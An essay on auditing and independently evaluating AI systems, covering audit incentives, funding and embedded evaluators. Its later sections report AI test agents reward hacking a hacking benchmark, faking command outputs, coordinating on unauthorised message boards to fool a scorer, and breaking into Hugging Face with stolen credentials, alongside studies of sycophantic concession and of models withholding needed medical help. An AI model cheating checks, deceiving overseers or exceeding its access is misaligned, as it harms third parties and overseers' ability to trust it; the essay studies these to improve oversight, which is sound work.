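3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, he says, she should defer, which makes his view closer to preemptionism in practice than the labels suggest. An audit can help with the first two situations by stating what it tested and where the assistant fails, and with the third by comparing the assistant with a nurse helpline. The audit can't identify what the woman left out of her message.

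People may also be poor at recognising the fourth situation. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 conversations, users think they know something that would reverse the advice, but the advice is wrong in only 10 of those 100. If they overrode the assistant every time, they would fix 10 answers and spoil 90. It would be much safer to tell the assistant the extra fact and ask again, which Lange also suggests. This takes little effort, but the woman must first realise that her father's death matters, and she would need medical knowledge to do so.

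Lange thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities in the required sense. They would need sustained accuracy in their field, ongoing checks on their reliability, and a way for users to notice when one of the four situations arises. Auditors could supply much of the first two.

### What a correct verdict leaves out

Suppose the assistant correctly tells the woman that her symptoms can wait. If she doesn't understand why, she may not know what to do when the tightness spreads to her jaw overnight. Someone who understood the reasons would know that the advice no longer applied. The assistant could add a list of warning signs, and an auditor could check it, so a user can get part of this benefit without much medical knowledge, though no list covers everything that might happen.

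A loss of understanding among doctors would be worse, because auditors depend on it. Lange worries that specialists who always defer to AI will lose the skill to check it. They would then also be worse at writing reference answers. If doctors came to agree with the assistant whether it was right or wrong, then by Goldman's formula their agreement would add no evidence that it was right. Most people can rely on audits only if some people keep checking for themselves.

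A user who can't follow the reasons is also badly placed to contest them. Arguing with the chatbot is a poor test of its answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) put 2,310 scripted challenges to each of 14 models after they had answered a question. The challenges, such as "That's baseless", criticised the answer without offering new evidence. The models apologised, praised the user or otherwise took the user's side in 85% of replies, but kept their original claim in 65%. When they explicitly apologised, they still kept the claim 59% of the time. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40%.

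Alnasser and colleagues didn't measure whether the models were right to stand firm. They used an AI judge to sort the replies, and it agreed only moderately with a human on what had happened to the claim. The results still show that an apology is weak evidence of whether the answer was wrong. Standing firm can mislead too. Karnatak and colleagues recount the case of *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court decisions it had cited were real. ChatGPT said they were, although it had made them up, and the court later sanctioned the lawyers. In health advice, the models that Alnasser and colleagues tested responded to 57% of challenges by deferring to an outside authority, often a doctor. That can be good advice, but someone else then has to settle the dispute.

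Contesting an answer is more useful when someone can correct the mistake. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *How should AI knowledge be governed?* that people accept teachers' judgments partly because students can appeal, get a second opinion and have errors corrected. An AI tutor's judgments influence students without any such process. An auditor could provide something similar by accepting users' complaints, sending them to doctors who weren't involved in the original grading, and publishing how many changed a reference answer.

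Complaints could also reveal faults in the audit's criteria. IatroBench, by Karnatak and colleagues, tests whether models withhold help that patients need. Five models gave more complete guidance when a question appeared to come from a doctor than when a patient asked about the same clinical facts. An AI grader found no such harm in 73% of the responses that a physician had rated as harmful for what they withheld. An auditor who used that grader would have certified many of those responses as safe. But a patient who couldn't reach her doctor would know that "please see your doctor" hadn't helped her, even if she didn't know the right dose.

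### Questions that turn on values

Some questions have no reference answer for an auditor to check against. If a patient asks whether to have another round of chemotherapy, doctors can estimate how much longer she might live and how ill the treatment will make her, but they can't look up whether the extra months are worth it to her. An auditor can check the estimates and whether the assistant presented them fairly and mentioned the alternatives, but marking "have the treatment" as correct would mean judging her values.

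The question about the tight chest also involves a value judgement. Suppose the woman considers a missed emergency 500 times as bad as a wasted trip to hospital. She should go if the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. Someone else might put the ratio at 100, perhaps because she has a disabled husband whom she can't leave alone, and should go only if the chance is above about 1%. At a risk of 0.5%, the first woman should go and the second should stay, although both believe the same facts. An auditor who counts one reply as right for both has chosen a ratio for them. The auditor would serve them better by certifying the risk and letting each decide, as long as the assistant explains the risk in terms they can use.

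A person can decide for herself in this sense without checking the medical facts firsthand. She can take the 0.5% figure on trust and still make a choice that reflects what she cares about. Often, she can safely hand over more of the decision than she should keep.

### Verdicts and evidence

An auditor can publish only a verdict, such as "passed", or also the evidence behind it. If the auditor publishes only a verdict, the user has to rely on the auditor's reputation. If the auditor also publishes the questions, the answers, the grades and the disagreements between graders, the user can check part of the audit herself. She can see whether any of the questions look like something she would type. A user who has had diabetes for twenty years can probably judge some of the answers about insulin.

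Most of the benefit of publishing the graded answers comes from other readers, who could not check the auditor's work if it published only a verdict. Suppose the auditor has misgraded 25 of 500 published answers. If 50 doctors each look at two answers picked at random, and would recognise a misgraded one, the chance that at least one of them finds a mistake is over 99%. The woman can benefit without being one of those doctors, as long as she knows that they can look and that she would probably hear about it if they found something serious.

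Once the auditor publishes its questions, the company can train its model on them, so the auditor needs new ones for the next round. Real users' messages may also contain private details that the auditor has to remove before publication. A company could use only the best answers in its advertising, and a competitor could publicize only the worst. Karnatak and colleagues warn about misinformed deference, in which people carefully study signs of reliability that are misleading. A page of selectively chosen examples could have this effect, so the auditor should publish the whole set or a random sample of it.

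Users also need a practical way to check a claim against its evidence. Karnatak and colleagues argue that a citation doesn't provide one if checking it takes hours of legal research, and a 200-page audit report has the same problem. They accept that companies can't always disclose everything, but say that nobody should present a system with incomplete disclosure as trustworthy for high-stakes use unless something else makes up for what is missing, such as an audit, a way to contest answers or a summary of the evidence. An audit used for this purpose shouldn't be another closed document.

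### Audits as rituals

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can become rituals that reassure people but give them little information about the work. Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Power observed that auditors often examine an organisation's own systems of control instead of what it does. The organisation learns to produce the records that auditors want, which can take time from the work or change how people do it. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually demand more auditing, so failures do little to weaken the practice.

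Staff at an AI company, for example, might hold a safety review before each release, keep minutes and file a signed form. An auditor could then confirm that every release has a form, even though nobody has established whether the reviews ever stopped a dangerous update or whether the assistant responds well to users who report chest pain.

The criticism applies less to an audit that grades the assistant's answers to real messages, because the auditor then examines the product itself. But this kind of audit can also become a ritual. If the questions become predictable, the company can improve its score without improving its advice, and the auditor can keep reporting the score long after it has stopped being a useful measure. Power's argument also doesn't show that audits fail in general. Field experiments have found that auditors report more truthfully when someone other than the auditee chooses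 and pays them, which suggests that some empty audits result from bad arrangements that people can change. A practical test is to ask what finding would have made the auditor refuse to approve the product, and whether that has ever happened.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a related criticism in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She argued that targets and audits can distort what professionals do, because people start to serve the indicator instead of the patient or the pupil. An AI health assistant, for example, could reduce its count of missed emergencies by sending nearly everyone to hospital. O'Neill also argued that people need to place trust in those who deserve it, rather than simply trust more. For that they need information they can assess and the chance to ask questions, so publishing more material doesn't help if nobody can use it. She favoured what she called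 intelligent accountability, in which people with the time and experience to judge the work report on it independently, and institutions keep some freedom to govern themselves.

Her argument for self-government is weaker for AI companies than for hospitals and universities, which have professional traditions that heavy auditing might damage. AI companies are young and have strong commercial reasons to release products quickly. Her point about assessable information is harder to answer. The woman at eleven at night has no time to question an auditor, and even if she did, she wouldn't know what to ask about grading. Patient groups, journalists and doctors can ask on her behalf before she needs the answer, but this only helps if the auditor has to reply to them.

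## Who pays the auditor and who controls the resources

The notice in the app can show the woman with the tight chest who paid for the audit, which will probably be the company that made the app. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

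An auditor has a reason to be lenient when the company it audits pays it. Suppose future work for the company is worth $2 million in profit, and an unfavourable report would end that work. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, the auditor can expect to profit from leniency unless exposure would cost it more than $40 million. A health assistant's mistakes are hard to see, so the chance of exposure may be even lower.

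A company can also get a flattering result from honest auditors. Suppose an assistant's true error rate is 5%. Ten auditors might report rates that vary around it with a standard deviation of one percentage point, because they choose different questions and some grade more strictly. A company that tried all ten and published only the lowest figure would, on average, tell users the error rate was about 3.5%.

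The best-known failure of this kind is that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the American energy company Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recount that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Enron's collapse cost thousands of people their jobs and pensions.

Credit ratings provide more systematic evidence about auditors than a single scandal does. Companies usually pay an agency to rate the bonds they issue. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

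After Enron, the United States created an oversight body for auditors and limited the other services they could sell to their clients. Three former heads of the financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it, and companies still hire and pay their own auditors. AI law is starting with the same arrangement. From 2028, Illinois will require frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance, according to MINT's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

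### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that a different arrangement can make auditors more honest comes from an experiment by Duflo and colleagues in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the study hired private auditors, who were supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney.

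As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary of the experiment, puts the average cost of a full audit at 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

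The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
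3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors most often reported readings just under the limit, which made a plant appear compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

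| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

("Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although the surplus of readings just under the limit shows that some auditors were still making numbers up. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

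About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at the others. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

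The dirtiest plants responded most because the regulator was most likely to threaten them with severe penalties. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

Because the first three parts of the system started together, the experiment can't separate their effects. The accuracy bonus began a year later, and reported pollution at the plants under the new system then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers did not assign the bonus at random and something else could have changed at the same time. There are also tentative signs that repeat measurements worked by themselves, since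 auditors under the old system reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked one of their plants.

The data do not isolate the effect of random assignment or of the central fund. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the package depends on the others. A plant can bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody repeats the measurements, and a reputation for leniency remains valuable despite the checks if plants still choose their auditors. The experiment therefore supports the whole package, but is much weaker evidence for a common fund alone, the part that proposals for AI audits most often adopt.

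### Repeating the measurement in an AI audit

Repeat measurement is the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same technology. If a second auditor asks a health assistant the same questions two weeks later, the answers may differ because the company has updated the product. Two doctors may also grade the same answer differently, even if both are honest.

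An auditor can avoid the first problem by saving the answers and having a second grader recheck a random sample. Suppose 25 of 500 answers are wrong, and a lenient auditor passes ten of them, so the published error rate is 3% instead of 5%. A second grader who rechecks 100 of the answers has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one of those ten, but will see only two on average. Given how often the clinicians in the psychiatric test disagreed, two disagreements in 100 look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

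An auditor's leniency would show up over many audits if its grades were repeatedly more favourable to the company than those from a second grading. In Gujarat, a team could audit up to 15 plants a year, each for several pollutants, so a pattern emerged quickly. There are far fewer leading AI developers than textile plants, so it could take years to gather as much evidence about an AI auditor.

Rechecking saved answers also can't reveal whether the auditor picked easy questions. An auditor who chose 500 simple questions and graded every answer correctly would earn the full accuracy bonus. In Gujarat, the regulations fixed which pollutants to measure. For a health assistant, the nearest equivalent is to have the fund, which pays the auditor, draw the questions from real users' messages.

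Random assignment costs more when the auditor has to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year in such cases. Longer assignments would matter for an audit of a developer's internal systems, but hardly for a test of an AI system's answers, which any competent team can start within weeks.

The fall in pollution also depended on plants expecting penalties. If nobody penalizes a company for its health assistant's error rate, an honest audit can still help users choose a product, but the company may have little reason to improve the assistant.

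### Other ways to pay for an AI audit

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the auditee pay the auditor, but don't recommend any yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. Someone could bias the result under each alternative.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million each. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie model their proposal on the TÜV, the German inspection associations. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers.

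The companies could still influence the fund. Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start it and let industry help decide who qualifies as an assessor. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes a report can stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent this, although the fund's managers might still prefer assessors who cause them no trouble. I also doubt the comparison with boilers holds for health advice. Brewery owners wanted strict inspections because a boiler explosion wrecked their own property, but an assistant that wrongly tells someone to wait before seeking care may cause its maker no loss.

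An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it has good reason to want an accurate audit. But it loses money only on harm that leads to a claim. If 1,000 people come to harm after an assistant tells them to wait, and only ten ever connect the harm with the app, the insurer has little reason to look for the other 990. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks may be too systemic to insure the way insurers cover cars, and that the approach needs liability laws that make developers pay for the harm they cause.

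A buyer, such as a hospital group that plans to offer the assistant to its patients, could pay for the audit. It wants a product that works, but it may also want a reassuring report if the assistant saves it money on nurses or it has already signed the contract. Each group also has a reason to wait for another to pay. Individual users have the least reason to want a flattering result, and a consumer association could collect a small fee from each of them to fund an audit. But once it published the results, people who hadn't paid would benefit just as much, so the association might struggle to raise enough.

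Most philanthropic donors gain nothing from a favorable audit result, though some may own shares in AI companies. Donors also decide what gets tested, and a foundation that worries about AI catastrophes may have no interest in testing advice about chest symptoms. Any donor can also lose interest and stop paying.

A government can pay auditors from taxes so that they don't depend on the companies for money, but this exposes them to pressure from ministers who control the budget and want AI investment. Public inspection can also fail. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because government inspections didn't seem to be enforcing pollution standards.

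An auditor could combine several sources of funding so that no single payer can close it down. This protects it much less if all the payers are AI companies, because they share an interest in lenient standards.

Testing a system's answers costs little enough that an auditor can do it without the company's money. Two doctors who each spend five minutes on each of 500 answers need about 83 hours in total. At $200 an hour, this costs about $17,000, or $200,000 a year if they repeat it every month. A medical charity could afford that, even after adding the cost of choosing the questions and analysing the results. Auditors should also publish their fees and hours. In Gujarat, anyone who compared the price of an audit with the cost of the laboratory work could have guessed that something was wrong.

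### Evaluators' finances in 2026

Much more money is now reaching the organisations that evaluate advanced AI. One of the best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). The figures aren't strictly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years, but the growth is large for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff.

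METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. CNBC reports that METR said it did not accept payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Its income comes mostly from foundations and individual donors, with some from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. However, METR acknowledges that it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies, which let it run their models without charge.

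Vals AI, the company behind the test of legal research tools, is a for-profit business. It raised $40 million in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. Its investors presumably expect a return, and if its revenue comes from AI developers, it has the usual conflict of interest of an auditor paid by the companies it audits.

Anthropic announced in September that staff from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside the company to test its safeguards, and that Anthropic would pay for this directly. It said it was paying because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. I find this explanation plausible, since no pooled fund exists yet, but the auditee is still choosing and paying its own evaluator. Temporary arrangements can also last because both sides get used to them.

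The UK's AI Security Institute is the main example of a well-funded public evaluator. Brundage and colleagues put its budget at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. Even so, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute had money and expertise but lacked adequate access to the system.

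### Control over models and computing power

Even an evaluator that accepts no money from a developer may need its cooperation. Developers mostly take part in outside evaluations voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may soften their conclusions to keep their access to future models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, propose a framework for describing such dependencies. It has four parts:

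- *Power* concerns who decides what to test and how, and who controls the models, computing power, data and funding that the test needs.
- *Access* concerns the terms on which the evaluator can use these resources, including time limits and restrictions on publishing.
- *Adequacy* concerns whether the resources allow a rigorous test that also fits the place where people use the system.
- *Independence* concerns whether the evaluator can choose what to test, publish the findings and carry on with the next model without anyone's approval.

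Adan and colleagues divide power into authority over the design of a test and authority over the resources. An evaluator can have both, only one, or neither, which gives four combinations. The examples in the last column are mine.

| Who leads the design | Who controls the resources | Name in the framework | Example for a health assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Evaluator, at least in part | Constrained independence | A charity writes the questions and pays for its own accounts and doctors, but can afford only one test a year |
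| Evaluator | Others | Dependent innovation | A university team writes the questions and runs them on free credits from the company |
| Others | Evaluator | Execution without design | A laboratory uses its own budget and equipment to run a test that the company designed |
| Others | Others | Extractive collaboration | Doctors translate and label questions for a test that the company designs and runs |

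Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, and to three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. Kenya's institute took part in a 2025 test of AI agents. Its researchers built tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the test, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. Adan and colleagues classify this as extractive collaboration, although the Kenyan staff were credited as co-authors.

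In the cases studied, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the resources never achieved more than partial independence. This is partly because the study's definition of independence requires the ability to run and repeat tests. The study also relied on published documents, which may omit some of what Kenya's researchers did. I think the framework is more useful for choosing a remedy than as evidence of how common the problem is. For example, more free credits would let the university team ask more questions, but would also give the company more to take away after a bad report.

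Suppose a woman in Mombasa tells an AI health assistant in Kiswahili that her chest feels tight. Kenyan researchers are probably the best people to judge whether the questions used to test the assistant resemble her message. But if they can't run the models, they can't repeat the test when the company updates the assistant, and have to wait until an institute in another country decides to do it.

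In Adan and colleagues' framework, an evaluator controls a philanthropic grant, at least while the grant lasts, but only partly controls free credits from a provider. By that standard, METR is more independent in its funding than in its use of the companies' models. It could spend some of its $71 million on tokens for models that are on sale, but it needs the developer's consent to access an unreleased model.

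An auditor who tests only a health assistant's answers can avoid most of these dependencies by buying ordinary accounts and paying the doctors from independent funds. The company could still close the accounts or threaten to sue, so researchers have called for legal protection for evaluators. An auditor who needs to inspect the model's internals or the company's records must get access from the company, even if the audit is independently funded.

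## Evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems or staff. Leading AI companies began promising to host embedded evaluators in September 2026, after outsiders had worked on site at OpenAI to investigate a security breach there.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

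OpenAI set narrow terms for the investigation. The researchers planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice. According to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the agreement limited them to seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was also out of scope. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, but Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary of the report that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. OpenAI could redact the report, but the researchers state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

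The investigators also couldn't query the internal model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the investigators could read what the agents had written, but they couldn't rerun that model under slightly different conditions to see what had caused its behavior.

OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Even if all three researchers had worked all six days, each would have had to read about 72 a day, so they left most of the reading to AI agents. OpenAI covered the computing cost, roughly $400,000 at its list prices. The analysis ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the break-in.

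The AI analysts were too ready to accept the rogue agents' reasoning. One rogue agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst thought the first might have exaggerated the problem because the other rogue agents had approved the change. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

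The investigation still revealed a lot about how the agents cheated. They were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, which required them to break into target programs and retrieve a secret string, the flag. One agent decided that its task had no legitimate solution and set up a message board on 8 July. Within four hours, agents on the board had worked out how the test generated its flags, which let them cheat on any task. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would disqualify any agent that had obviously cheated, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. Some ended their own runs early to gather information about the scorer for the others. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked command outputs, although the ones the researchers saw were trial attempts that were easy to notice.

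About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began after one of them found credentials for the site. OpenAI first said the agents had wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators found that some did, but the most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hiding the solutions better would therefore not have removed the main motive.

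The findings about the message board, the stolen credentials and the faked outputs are more solid, because a person can check them by reading a few transcripts. The report's most reassuring finding, that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, is harder to check because it depends on a search through all the transcripts. A credulous AI analyst would make deception look rarer than it was.

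### The promises of September 2026

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to WAMC's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. As reported, this commitment is much weaker than Altman's, because a company could meet it without embedding the auditor.

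Anthropic's paid arrangement with Accenture was the first embedded partnership, and WAMC reports that the evaluators will have employee-like access. But Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and the two companies didn't mention this possible conflict of interest in their press releases. An evaluator who finds a serious fault in Anthropic's safeguards would make those tools harder for another Accenture team to sell. No comparable arrangement at Google, Meta, SpaceXAI or Nvidia seems to have become public.

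### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. All three believe the stated reasons were a pretext. In a letter to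 OpenAI's safety leadership, they said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and urged the company to keep its promise on outside evaluators.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI also claimed the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm.

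Neither side has published evidence that would let outsiders choose between these accounts. The two are partly compatible, since an employee could break a rule on confidential information while doing what he considered his job. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify pulling back from METR. OpenAI did not pull back entirely, since it signed agreements with METR and other evaluators in November. The effect on other staff may last longer. Because OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the three did wrong, an employee who knows about a dropped safety test now has a reason to keep quiet when an evaluator asks, even if OpenAI's account is entirely true.

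### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments. They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internals. The terms in the table come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, press coverage, and Mowshowitz's (2026) blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo.

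| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Monitor and debug training runs by analysing models' internals | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
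| Duration | Four months, six people | – | – | Six weeks from early December |
| Systems and records | Selected models, including unreleased ones, and relevant training, test and monitoring data | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Saved versions of the model and records of training, tests and monitoring, all from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
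| Interviews with staff | Staff whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | – | – | – |
| Redaction by OpenAI | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings as the work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Findings, after redaction | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
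| Conflicts of interest | – | – | – | OpenAI screens the assessors; no payment |
| Cooling-off period | – | – | – | None in the published terms |
| Right to describe limits | Yes, including the effect of redactions | – | – | Yes, including which requests OpenAI declined |

(A dash means that these sources give no specific term. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.)

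The assessors have much more time than earlier outside testers had. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra before release, although a standard for evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary. If Apollo's six people work full time, they will have about 500 working days between them. The three Hugging Face investigators had at most 18. The assessors can also examine a model during training, while companies have usually called in outsiders only shortly before a release.

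METR can set its own priorities within the training run. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. In that proposal, METR said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

Apollo's terms give OpenAI considerable control over whether Apollo can publish what staff tell its assessors. If an engineer says that her team skipped a safety test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the records. This keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI withhold an inconvenient fact that nobody wrote down. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how that limits its conclusions, which would at least show readers that something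 was missing.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or would reveal intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Outsiders will find it hard to tell why OpenAI withheld something, since data that embarrasses a company can also contain trade secrets.

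Transluce cannot publish problems it finds in internal-only models. This could matter a great deal, because the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was internal. Transluce can take its complete findings, and any disputes, to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on findings that the public never sees, but outsiders would then have difficulty checking whether it did.

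A cooling-off period would stop an assessor from taking a job with the company, or with a rival, for some time after the assessment. Without one, an assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to judge it leniently. OpenAI also has a reason to want the rule, since AI companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors. Screening assessors for conflicts before they start helps with existing ties, but not with job offers made during the assessment. Organisations can have similar conflicts. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems fair, given that the assessment's main readers are OpenAI's own researchers.

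### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

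Interviews with company-approved staff can easily miss a problem. Suppose three of 200 relevant employees know about a skipped test, and OpenAI approves 20 people for interviews. If it picked them at random, the chance of including at least one of the three would be 27%. If it picked people it trusted to be discreet, the chance would probably be lower. An assessor who could pick 20 of the 200 at random from the staff directory would have the 27% chance, and one who could search Slack might learn about the skipped test without interviewing anyone.

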